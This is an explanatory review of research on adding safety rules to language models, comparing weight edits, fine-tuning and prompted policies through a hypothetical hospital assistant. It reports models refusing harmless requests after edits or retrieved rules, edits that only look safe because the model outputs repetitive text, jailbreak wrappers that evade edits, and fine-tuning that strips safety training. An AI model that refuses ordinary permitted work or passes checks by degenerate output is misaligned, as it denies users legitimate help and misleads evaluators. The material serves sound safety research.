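Changing the wrapper around a question weakened the edits more than changing the question itself. After an FT-L edit, effectiveness fell by about 50 percentage points with a new wrapper and about one point with a new question. After a DINM edit, it fell by about 19 points with a new wrapper and did not fall with a new question. An edit attached to the harm in the question should show the reverse pattern.

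Part of that gap comes from the choice of wrappers. Wang and colleagues set aside only three for the new-wrapper tests, and the model already did worse on these before any edit. Comparing the share of unsafe answers that each edit removed is fairer, and it narrows the gap for DINM but doesn't close it. With a new question in the same wrapper, FT-L and DINM each removed about 94% of unsafe answers. With the same question in a new wrapper, DINM removed 71% and FT-L only 33%.

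The most likely reason is that a wrapper can be a long paragraph around a question of eight or ten words, so the model probably represents two requests with the same wrapper very similarly, whatever they ask for. A weight change most strongly affects inputs that the model represents similarly, so it would carry over to other requests with the same wrapper. This is an inference from the scores, and SafeEdit doesn't include the most direct test of it, which would be to put a harmless question inside an attack wrapper.

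The results by category support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues edited LLaMA2 on a privacy case, it gave safe answers to about 74% to 75% of attacks in each of the other eight categories. Edits on most other categories gave similar figures. If the privacy edit had taught the model something about privacy, it should have helped more with neighbouring harms than with, say, pornography, and there is no sign that it did. So even if the hospital's edit about releasing records succeeds across many categories, that doesn't show that it helps with re-identification in particular.

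### How much of the protection came from the reminder

DINM combines a trained rule with an in-context one, because the reminder stays in the prompt during testing. Wang and colleagues also tested DINM with each part removed in turn. The table shows the share of safe answers to new questions. This is the closest their study comes to comparing trained rules with in-context ones.

| Version | LLaMA2, same wrapper (%) | LLaMA2, new wrapper (%) | Mistral, same wrapper (%) | Mistral, new wrapper (%) |
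|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.6 | 21.2 | 43.3 | 48.7 |
| Reminder only | 63.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 74.8 |
| Edit only | 98.9 | 52.2 | 95.4 | 60.6 |
| Both | 96.6 | 77.5 | 99.6 | 93.6 |

The edit worked far better than the reminder when the wrapper was familiar. In a new wrapper, the reminder alone did slightly better than the edit on LLaMA2 and clearly better on Mistral, although it was vague and did not refer to harm. A more explicit reminder to refuse unsafe requests directly raised DINM's score on LLaMA2 from 77.3% to 90.9% for the same question in a new wrapper.

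The reminder also makes the editors harder to compare, because the description of FT-L mentions nothing similar. Without the reminder, DINM's lead over FT-L on new questions in new wrappers shrinks from 39 points to 13.

The choice of layer still mattered. When the researchers edited a randomly chosen layer instead, LLaMA2's score on new questions in new wrappers fell from 77.5% to 60.1%. The position of the filler tokens that even out input lengths also mattered, though it has nothing to do with safety. Putting them before the text instead of after it lowered the score from 77.5% to 62.2%.

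Even so, a single edit compared well with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA2 on SafeEdit's training data. On a separate test set, 70.7% of its answers to new questions in new wrappers were safe after supervised fine-tuning, and 77.3% were safe after DPO. Three models, each edited with DINM on a single, different case, scored 79.0%, 83.2% and 87.2%.

### Refusals that attach to harmless wording

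Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals also teaches a model to associate refusal with wording that has nothing to do with harm. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful training requests so that only the harmless parts remained. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. They tested these requests on a version of Llama-3-8B whose safety training had been removed.

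The model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before training and all of them after training on the harmful originals paired with refusals. Mixing general harmless requests into the training data lowered the rate only to 71.4%. The model refused 45.4% of the time even on rewrites that kept little of the original, such as a general question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

Harmless data that resembled the harmful data worked better. The model refused 95.8% of a set of school mathematics problems with about 22,000 general requests in the mix, but only 1.0% with 248 requests built from the harmless rewrites. Protection weakened a little, as the success rate of harmful prompts on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. A keyword search counted the refusals, so the refusal rates are rough, but counting errors could hardly explain such a large drop in refusals. The hospital could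 use the same approach by pairing each refused request for a record with a similar request that the assistant should answer, such as one for visiting hours.

Fine-tuning a model on a single refusal sometimes makes it refuse very different harmful requests too. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) undid models' safety training by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then fine-tuned each model on one question about bypassing security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.5% of harmful instructions at the start, 95.5% after the harmful training, and none after the single refusal. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 23.6%, 98.5% and 16.4%.

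The effect depended on which refusal was used. In a similar test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each of three general refusals reduced compliance with harmful instructions to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about tailored financial advice left it at 15.2%. According to Zhang and colleagues, one general refusal can have a broad effect because the weight change it produces overlaps heavily with the average change from a large set of refusals.

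This weakens the idea that a refusal always stays limited to the form of its example, but the models had already learned to refuse before the experiment. The harmful training may have suppressed that behaviour without erasing it, in which case the single example restored an old rule instead of teaching a new one. The tests also used openly harmful instructions, whereas the weakness in SafeEdit appeared when requests were disguised in a new way. The two results are consistent if a model with earlier safety training extends a refusal easily to other plain requests but poorly to requests in unfamiliar disguises.

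*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) reports that editing an agent's behaviour in chosen scenarios also changed its moral choices in other scenarios, and that edits could make those choices more harmful as easily as more ethical.

### Safe answers that are only broken text

In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran DINM on six models with 50 SafeEdit cases. A model that writes the same word over and over will pass a test for harmful content, so they added a detector for extreme repetition to the usual safety classifier.

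Unsafe answers nearly disappeared, as in the original study, but only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing except repetition. The researchers call these false successes "pseudo-detoxification". Stronger edits, with larger or more training steps, generally made unsafe answers rarer and repetition more common.

This experiment does not directly overturn the earlier Mistral scores, because it used the same step size for every model, and that size was 50 times larger than the one Wang and colleagues had used for Mistral. But when Dong and colleagues tried smaller steps on Mistral, the number of unsafe answers fell only to a moderate level. Wang and colleagues also noticed repetition in one of their own edited Mistral models, which answered a question about selling stolen art by stating again and again that this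 is against the law. That answer is at least a refusal, unlike a string of identical words, but the repetition is a reason to discount DINM's 93% to 99% on Mistral. The LLaMA2 scores also deserve some caution, because a measure of fluency fell from 6.66 to 5.28 after the edit.

### Ten edits in a row

SafeEdit resets the model after each edit, but a hospital would want all its rules in one model. Dong and colleagues therefore applied ten edits in a row without resetting the model. After each edit, they tested all ten cases and counted unsafe or repetitive answers as failures. They had first chosen the settings that gave each model the fewest failures.

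Llama2-7B was the only model in which failures fell steadily as edits accumulated, the pattern expected if their effects added up. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became much more repetitive. Ministral-8B did not, but it gave more unsafe answers, and its edits seemed to interfere with one another. Qwen2-7B, which had held up best in the single-edit test, improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits.

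The test used ten cases in one random order, so it doesn't establish how many edits make a given model fail. But a method that depends on a lucky order of edits is poorly suited to a policy with a dozen rules. Long runs of factual edits can damage models too.

### The same edit in another language

Translating a request changes all its words but keeps its meaning, so translation is another way to test whether an edit depends on wording or meaning. Dong and colleagues translated 100 attacks into eight languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. They compared DINM with FT-M, an improved version of FT-L. The table shows how many of Qwen2-7B's 100 answers were unsafe.

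| Editor | English attacks, English edit | Chinese attacks, Chinese edit | Chinese attacks, English edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 86 | 86 |
| DINM | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| FT-M | 31 | 82 | 41 |

Two human annotators labelled the same answers, and their counts differed from the classifier's by at most four.

With DINM, an English edit protected the model against Chinese attacks as well as a Chinese edit did. The FT-M results are harder to interpret, because its Chinese edits achieved almost nothing, yet its English edits halved the number of unsafe Chinese answers. Across all the models and languages they tested, however, Dong and colleagues found little sign that FT-M edits transfer. Even with DINM, most of the other models lost much of their protection when the attack was in a different language from the edit. DINM also worked less well in those models when the edit and attack were in the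 same language, especially in Bengali and Hindi.

The DINM result for Qwen2-7B suggests that an edit can make a model refuse based on more than a prompt's surface wording. It doesn't show that the model refuses because the request is harmful, since the text wrapped around the request still sets up the same pretence when translated. The edited model could also succeed in any language by refusing nearly everything.

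### What happens to harmless instructions

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Adaptive Detoxification* by giving each model harmless instructions before and after an edit and scoring how similar the two answers were in meaning. This is the locality rate defined earlier, but with a similarity score instead of a yes-or-no check. Two helpful answers worded differently lose some points, so a middling score is hard to interpret. A very low score means the model has stopped giving its old answers. The table shows this score beside the share of safe answers to harmful requests, averaged over SafeEdit's four variations. ToxEdit is the editor Lu and colleagues propose.

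| Model | Editor | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) | Similarity on harmless instructions (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | FT-L | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| | DINM | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| | ToxEdit | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | FT-L | 90.6 | 64.7 |
| | DINM | 99.4 | 3.9 |
| | ToxEdit | 98.6 | 95.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | FT-L | 19.8 | 95.4 |
| | DINM | 74.0 | 66.2 |
| | ToxEdit | 98.0 | 94.6 |

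After a DINM edit, LLaMA3 responded to a question about what to feed a sick girlfriend with a string of apologies, and LLaMA2 labeled a question about the differences between two programming languages unreasonable. Much of DINM's apparent success in extending a refusal to new wrappers may therefore come from making the models refuse almost any instruction. Across the three models, both FT-L and DINM disturbed harmless answers more in the models they protected better.

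SafeEdit's own checks, which covered trivia questions and summaries, had missed most of the damage. LLaMA2's trivia score fell only from 55.2% to 53.4% after a DINM edit. Mistral's fell further, though, and Wang and colleagues saw edited models respond with an apology when asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court. Removing the part of DINM's loss that should protect ordinary answers left the trivia and summary scores about the same. That part compares the old and new models on only one ordinary request per edit, a very small sample of what users might ask.

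ToxEdit avoids the trade-off by separating the decision to refuse from the refusal itself. It copies one matrix and edits only the copy, again using a single harmful request and a safe answer. A linear classifier labels each request as harmful or harmless based on the model's internal state at the request's last token. Requests it labels harmful pass through the edited copy, and the rest pass through the original. The classifier was trained on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and it worked best between layers 10 and 15.

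The division resembles SERAC's. The edit taught the model to refuse, but nearly all of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones comes from the detector. When Lu and colleagues removed the detector from LLaMA3 and sent every request through the edited matrix, safe answers rose slightly, to 99.3%, but similarity on harmless instructions fell from 95.4 to 6.7.

How far the rule carries over therefore depends on the detector's training data. When that data included no wrapped requests, the share of safe answers to new questions in new wrappers fell from 98.7% to 74.4%. When the data came from other sources, the model still refused nearly all harmful requests, but similarity on harmless instructions dropped to about 65. A hospital would have to train the detector on its own harmless requests, including the many that mention patients by name.

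It would also have to include any recorded approval in the prompt, because otherwise the detector could not tell an approved request for a record from an unapproved one.

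## Damage to nearby behaviour and conflicts between rules

Adding a rule can damage behaviour that was already good. Editing the weights also disturbs whatever the model represents similarly, and errors can accumulate over many edits until the model is useless. Rules in a prompt don't change the weights, but they can contradict one another, be overlooked in a long list, or make the model refuse harmless requests.

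### How errors add up over many edits

A single ROME edit usually does little harm at the other keys it overlaps with. But each new edit fits only its own fact, and ROME does not go back to repair the earlier ones. Suppose the first edit makes the matrix return $v_1$ for the key $k_1$. After $T$ edits, the matrix returns

$$W_Tk_1=v_1+\sum_{t=2}^{T}s_t(k_1)\,\big(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t\big),$$

where $s_t(k_1)$ is how strongly edit number $t$ applies at the first key. The whole sum is error.

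In an example with invented figures, every edit moves its own output by one unit, and every later edit overlaps with the first by 0.04, roughly the average similarity that Liu and colleagues found between keys for different subjects. If the movements point in random directions, 1,000 later edits shift the first answer by about 1.3 units, more than the one unit from the original edit. If they all point the same way, the shift is 40 units.

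How closely the edits align therefore matters a great deal. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) splits the interference between two edits into a part from an average shared by all the edits and a part specific to that pair. Normalizing the edits removes the shared part, which would otherwise push everything in the same direction.

The total damage from many edits may be greater than the sum of the damage from each. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), damage grows in proportion to the number of edits in the worst case, provided the main directions of the model's internal representations stay fixed. In practice, repeated editing shifts those directions too. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) breaks the MLP matrices of LLaMA3-8B into independent input-output mappings and finds that the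 strongest ones are closely tied to the model's general abilities. Accumulated edits corrupt these mappings, which would explain how a model can lose fluency after edits that concern only facts.

### Scores that depended on knowing the answer

Much of the editing literature overstated how well edits work, because its tests gave away part of the answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers, applying each edit to the original model. When they asked the questions as an ordinary test would, the six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

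One cause is *teacher forcing*, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words of the answer, whatever the model would have written, and checks whether it predicts the next one. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the tester supplies "Wilhelm" and checks for "Conrad", so a wrong first word can't cause errors later in the answer. The usual tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. Without that cutoff, one edited model wrote Röntgen's name over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly answered "April 1st", then kept writing and contradicted itself.

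Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions. Each column of the table adds one realistic condition to those before it. In the fourth column, the judge is a language model that marks each answer right or wrong, whereas the usual score gives credit for partly correct answers. GRACE and WISE keep edits in memory modules added to the network.

| Editor | Usual test (%) | Task instructions in prompt (%) | Model writes freely (%) | Right-or-wrong judge (%) | Model stops by itself (%) |
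|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Scores for FT-M, ROME and MEMIT fell by 8 to 14 points when testing no longer used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct preceding words. They fell by another 18 to 23 points when the models ended their own answers instead of having them cut off, so the cut-off had inflated scores more than teacher forcing had. Later work has begun to change its tests. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure.

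The same mistake can occur in safety testing. A test that checks only the first sentence of an answer will pass one that begins "I can't release that record" and then gives the record.

### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits, one after another, to each of three models. Average success on the edited questions fell to about 9%. ROME, MEMIT and MEND scored 0.2% or less and preserved almost none of the models' answers to unrelated questions. FT-M did best on the edited questions, with 23% to 53%, but preserved only 0.4% to 20% of unrelated answers. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but got at most 2.2% of the edited questions right.

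In a smaller experiment, Llama-3-8B received five batches of 20 edits with MEMIT, and the earlier batches were retested after each new one. Success on the first batch dropped sharply as more were added, and edits in the later batches also succeeded less often. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in a single batch, which suggests that an owner who must use it should collect changes and apply them together. FT-M got worse with larger batches, so this advice doesn't apply to every editor.

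A model can go through thousands of edits without collapsing, at least when the edits change facts. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) describes an editing method that stays stable through 10,000 edits on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It penalizes drift from the original weights but doesn't forbid it. *HiEdit* (2026) edits different layers for different facts. In examples from Llama-3-8B, the edited model still reproduced both old and recent edits correctly after 20,000 edits, while models edited with competing methods often lost the earlier edits or produced broken text.

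A hospital has only dozens of rules, so the results at 1,000 edits overstate its risk in one way. They also understate it in another way, because editing in ten refusals one after another was enough to harm most of the models in the detoxification tests described earlier.

### Neighbours that change with the edit

Even one edit can do considerable damage to closely related facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, sorted the facts around each edit into those that should change with it and those that should stay the same. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Single edits had seemed almost harmless in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, where a typical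 test question after an edit about a photographer's husband was when London's clock tower was built. Much of the difference is probably due to how closely the test questions relate to the edit.

Huang and colleagues also examined which edits spread well and which spread badly. Wanted changes were more common when the edited key was moderately close to its neighbours, but very close keys could make them rarer when the neighbouring facts needed different answers. Unwanted changes became more common as the facts to be preserved lay closer to the edit. The clearest warning sign was many such facts lying close together, in which case more of them went wrong, with no comparable gain in wanted changes.

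The mixed result makes sense for an editor that changes a matrix. After an edit to Messi's team, his league must also change, but to a different answer. If the two facts have nearly the same key, the matrix can return two quite different values only if it is very sensitive to small differences in its input. Having a key close to that of the edited fact also doesn't help preserve a fact that should stay the same.

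This evidence is correlational because the researchers grouped naturally occurring facts by closeness and did not vary closeness while holding the rest fixed. A third property, such as how well known the subject is, could therefore explain part of the pattern. Results from their own editing method give some indirect support. The method restrains edits more when their keys lie close to facts that should survive, and without that restraint its score on one test of preserved facts in LLaMA3 fell from 72.4% to 56.1%. However, the restraint also limits the size of every edit, close or not, so closeness may not account for the whole drop.

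Facts or requests with similar representations inside a model are not always similar in meaning. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that even the best editor they tested severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts, and that edits tend to disturb facts with similar embeddings first. A tester who chooses related requests by topic will miss some of these effects. For the hospital's rule, it would be better to run a large sample of ordinary requests through the model and test those whose internal states are closest to that of the edited request.

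Ordinary safety training has a similar side effect on a larger scale. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89, across 32 systems, between how safe a model is and how often it refuses harmless requests.

### When two rules in the prompt disagree

A rule in the prompt can't damage the model's weights, but the model may follow a conflicting rule instead. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as two different ways of capitalizing the same field name. They changed only where each instruction appeared, and used code to score nearly 1.9 million replies.

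The position of two conflicting lines strongly affected which one a model followed. When both were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. That share was only 23% to 63% when the lines were in separate messages. When a policy at the start of the system prompt conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model followed the later line in most cases. Models in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, followed the policy in most of the replies in which they acted at all. OpenAI had trained those models to rank system messages above user messages, so the authority of an in-context rule depends partly on training.

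Putting a policy in the system prompt did not consistently help. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy placed there took precedence less often than the same text labelled as a policy and sent first in a user message. The difference was 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model tested.

Suppose an emergency physician asks for Maria Keller's record, and the search returns both the privacy rule and the rule about answering emergency physicians without delay. If the hospital's model behaves like these models, the wording of the request could affect which rule it follows by changing which one the search ranks first. The staff would probably not learn of the conflict, because a keyword search of the replies found that at most 2.9% mentioned a conflict or hedged about it.

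Stating priorities helps some models. With written reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B followed numbered priorities about 91% of the time, up from 73% without it, while the smallest models stayed close to 50%. Laddha and colleagues could rule out 95% reliability for every model, even with two levels of priority. Most of the conflicts they tested were over arbitrary choices, though, and a model might give more weight to a rule that protects someone. The hospital could avoid relying on priorities by stating in a single rule what happens in an emergency.

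### When the list of rules gets long

Rules can also weaken one another even when they don't contradict each other. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules about wording and format, such as words to include or avoid. The table shows how often an essay obeyed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules (%) | 20 rules (%) | 40 rules (%) | 80 rules (%) |
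|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

A longer list offers more chances to break a rule, but that explains only part of this fall. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in a list of 80 as in a list of 10, and its errors had been independent, about 60% of the essays would have been perfect, but none were. At least some rules became harder to follow as the list grew, perhaps because it's hard to fit dozens of required words into a short essay of fixed length. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

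*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) removed that kind of competition by using rules that each replace one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could follow about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19.

Kutomanov also reviews earlier work relevant to where a safety rule should go. In IFScale, a test of 20 models, most errors on long lists of instructions were omissions, and with 150 to 200 instructions the models broke the later ones noticeably more often. Many safety rules are prohibitions, and when Mittal gave models a demanding second task, they followed prohibitions almost as well as before. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of an answer. Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

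Only one of these tests used actual safety policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) puts a policy in the prompt and asks a model to judge content against it. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, which was built for this task, scored 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time and 23.6% when it had the whole policy. Exceptions and conditions made the task considerably harder. The best model overall, GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2%, and models of that class depended less on having the rules separated.

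These results support retrieval, since a search can insert three rules into the prompt and leave out a hundred others. But the search may still pick the wrong rules. A reasonable compromise is to include the few rules that must never fail in every prompt and retrieve the rest.

### Harmless requests beside alarming text

A rule or document in the prompt can also make a model refuse too much. The request for an age-group count and the hospital's rule on releasing records both mention patients, so a search may well retrieve the rule for that request. A model may then refuse to do the count just because the rule is in its prompt.

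Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured a version of this with retrieved documents. Their benchmark, RagRefuse, pairs harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven retrieved passages, some of them harmful. For example, a harmless question about the clinical steps in evaluating chest pain comes with useful passages and one about a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

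Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama seldom refused when all the passages were harmless, and it refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew. It refused most often on chemistry questions, followed by medicine and law. Most sets of passages in the test contained something harmful, so the 53.4% average does not estimate how often Llama would refuse harmless questions in ordinary use. In the earlier experiments with Wikipedia paragraphs, retrieved text weakened refusals, so retrieval can strengthen or weaken a model's refusals depending on what it returns.

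Maskey and colleagues reduced Llama's refusals of harmless questions to 4.3% by pushing its internal state towards the states it had when it answered such questions normally. However, they tuned the method on part of the test set. Their results also cover only harmless questions, so it is unclear how many harmful ones the adjusted model would have answered.

RagRefuse contains no retrieved rules, but rules could plausibly have the same effect. A rule has to describe what it forbids, and a store of refused requests, like the one in Safety Context Retrieval, puts actual harmful requests in the prompt. Rules can cause false alarms in judgement tasks. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026), a model that checked unrelated images against written regulations wrongly reported a violation 12.1% of the time overall, and 52.8% of the time for a rule on dangerous organizations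 and individuals. When the researchers replaced each regulation with a set of small, neutrally worded checks, the overall rate fell to 2.0%.

The hospital could do the same. The age-group count clearly passes if the question is "Does the answer contain a name, date of birth or record number?", whereas "Could this compromise patient privacy?" encourages a yes. Adding more warnings is a poor substitute. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026) tested an assistant for brain recordings and found that the fullest set of background text gave the most exact answers but a slightly lower rate of safe responses than a smaller set. One explanation it offers is that extra restrictions turned some conditional answers into refusals.

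### Withdrawing a rule

If the law changes and the hospital no longer needs one of its rules, someone can delete that rule from the store, and later searches won't return it. A rule trained into the weights usually isn't a separate piece that someone can delete.

In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried to make trained policies removable. A second network takes a set of safety policies as input and produces a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, which the developer adds to a model whose own weights stay frozen. To withdraw a policy, the developer hides it from the second network, which then produces a different adapter. The second network was trained on answers written with and without each policy so that it could learn each policy's effect.

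The switch only partly worked. With a policy off, the models reasoned about it less and generally gave fewer safe answers in that category, but they still refused requests involving some harms, including violence. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the original model, whose developers had already trained it to refuse such requests, so the refusals didn't come from the adapter and it can't switch them off.

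Their comparison with policies in the prompt supports that explanation. They withdrew the policies on privacy and sexual content from a 7-billion-parameter model and left the one on misinformation in force. The table shows how many answers contained explicit reasoning about each policy before and after the change.

| Where the policies were | Privacy (withdrawn) | Sexual content (withdrawn) | Misinformation (kept) |
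|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 148 → 84 | 109 → 61 | 226 → 143 |
| Adapter | 172 → 79 | 97 → 66 | 266 → 359 |

Deleting a policy from the prompt removes it completely, so when the model still reasoned about privacy in 84 answers, that reasoning must have come from its earlier training or from the requests themselves. The last column shows a bigger problem for anyone who wants to manage rules one by one, because withdrawing two policies also changed how often the model considered a third. It considered the third policy less often with the prompt and more often with the adapter.

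The adapter's training may also affect the model's answers when a policy is switched off. After the first of two training stages, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 90.9% of the time with the relevant policy off, compared with 80.0% for the original model. The other policies were still on, which may explain some of the gap, and the researchers designed the second stage to make the model's behaviour differ more clearly between a policy being on and off.

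Ordinary fine-tuning has no such switch. Developers can train a model to stop refusing, but the withdrawn rule could return when the hospital later trains it on something else, much as a single example restored refusals in the experiments described earlier.

A ROME-style edit is easier to remove because it is a matrix that the owner can save and later subtract. Subtraction reverses the latest edit exactly but an older one only approximately, because ROME calculated the later edits with the older one in place. If a later edit's key overlaps with the removed edit by 0.04, the output for that key shifts by 4% of the removed edit. One removal with this much overlap is unlikely to matter, but many could.

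### Finding the cause and undoing it

When the assistant refuses the age-group count, staff can check whether a rule in the prompt is responsible by removing one rule at a time from the logged prompt and rerunning the request, several times if the model's answers vary. If the refusal disappears when the privacy rule is removed, they have found the cause and can rewrite the rule the same day. Conflicts between rules take more work to find, because ten rules make 45 pairs. The log also has to be complete enough to rerun the request. "What the LLM Should Not Say" recommends keeping versions of the retrieved material and recording which parts were missing from a given prompt.

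A refusal caused by a change to the weights leaves no comparable record in the log. Staff can compare the model with a copy saved before the change, which shows whether the change caused the refusal but not which training example did. Restoring the copy undoes the damage completely, but also removes every improvement made since. Staff will make the comparison only if someone notices the problem, which is less likely when the refused request has no obvious connection to the rule.

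Before release, a trained model can be easier to test than a store of retrieved rules. The trained model has the same weights for every user, so one large test covers the version that everyone will get. A store of 100 rules that supplies three at a time can produce 161,700 different sets, even ignoring order, which is too many to test in practice.

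## Reworded requests and related harms: written policies compared with training

*PolicyAlign*, published in June 2026, most directly compares putting a written policy in a model's prompt with training the same policy into other copies of the model. Every version received the same harmful requests, and training gave better protection against disguised ones. In another study, which used guidelines tailored to the attacks, prompting protected one of its models better than training did. Neither study tests separately whether a rule written for one harm extends to a different one.

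### One policy in two places

The general policy in *PolicyAlign* comes from a risk profile for generative AI by NIST, the US standards agency. It covers weapons, violent content, information security, privacy and several other risks. The researchers rewrote it as instructions to a model and compared these versions, among others:

- **Baseline:** the model as its developer released it.
- **Policy in the prompt:** the same model with the policy in its system prompt.
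- **Fine-tuning:** a copy that learned to imitate safe answers written by a stronger model.
- **Distillation:** a copy that learned to answer without the policy as it would with it. This is the researchers' own method.

Distillation needs harmful requests to practise on. The researchers gave the policy to a strong model and asked it to write requests that would violate it, with varied kinds of violation, severity and wording. Many such requests teach a model nothing because it already refuses them. For each request $x$, the researchers therefore collected one answer from the model without the policy (the student, $y_S$) and one from the model with it (the teacher, $y_T$), and calculated

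$$s(x)=\bar\ell_\theta(y_S\mid x)-\bar\ell_\theta(y_T\mid x),$$

where $\bar\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to an answer. The score is high when the student strongly prefers its own answer to the one guided by the policy, and training used only the highest-scoring requests. If the hospital's assistant already refused "Send me Maria Keller's full record", that request would score low. The one about the woman in bed 12 would score high if the assistant refused it only with the policy in view.

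In training, the student writes an answer $\hat y$ to each request, and the loss compares its choices with the teacher's at every token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,C,\hat y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The student and the teacher both receive the request and the answer so far, but only the teacher receives the policy $C$. Suppose the next token can only start a refusal or a disclosure, and the teacher assigns the refusal a probability of 90%. If the student assigns it 20%, that token adds 1.36 to the loss. At 60% it adds 0.31, and at 90% it adds nothing. The formula weights each possible token by the student's probability, so the loss is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that the teacher assigns a low one.

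Because the student is trained on its own answers, it doesn't have to adopt another model's style. This may explain why distillation did less damage than fine-tuning to unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test from 53.4% to 40.4%, whereas the distilled model scored 54.2%.

### Results on disguised requests

The main tests used two sets of disguised requests. WildJailbreak draws its disguises from real conversations with chatbots, and Fortress covers national security and public safety. The XSTest column shows how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model answered in full.

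| Model | Version | WildJailbreak: unsafe answers (%) | Fortress: unsafe answers (%) | XSTest: harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Baseline | 62.3 | 61.0 | 94.4 |
| | Policy in the prompt | 33.3 | 43.2 | 85.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 13.7 | 17.8 | 81.6 |
| | Distillation | 12.4 | 15.4 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Baseline | 47.8 | 46.4 | 96.4 |
| | Policy in the prompt | 12.6 | 16.6 | 82.4 |
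| | Fine-tuning | 4.6 | 7.6 | 80.0 |
| | Distillation | 4.8 | 7.2 | 90.4 |

Tests with direct harmful requests showed little difference between the three methods. On two sets of such requests, all three kept Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers below 1%, but the baseline rates were already only 2.2% and 0.6%. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that the placement of the policy made no difference.

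On WildJailbreak, the distilled model gave fewer unsafe answers than the model with the policy in its prompt, by 21 percentage points at 7B and 8 at 14B. The gap is smaller at 14B in large part because the larger model gave fewer unsafe answers with either method. At both sizes, the model with the policy in its prompt gave about 2.7 times as many unsafe answers as the distilled one. But the written policy worked better in the larger model, removing 74% of its unsafe answers compared with 47% for the smaller model. The results don't show whether the gap would close in a much larger model.

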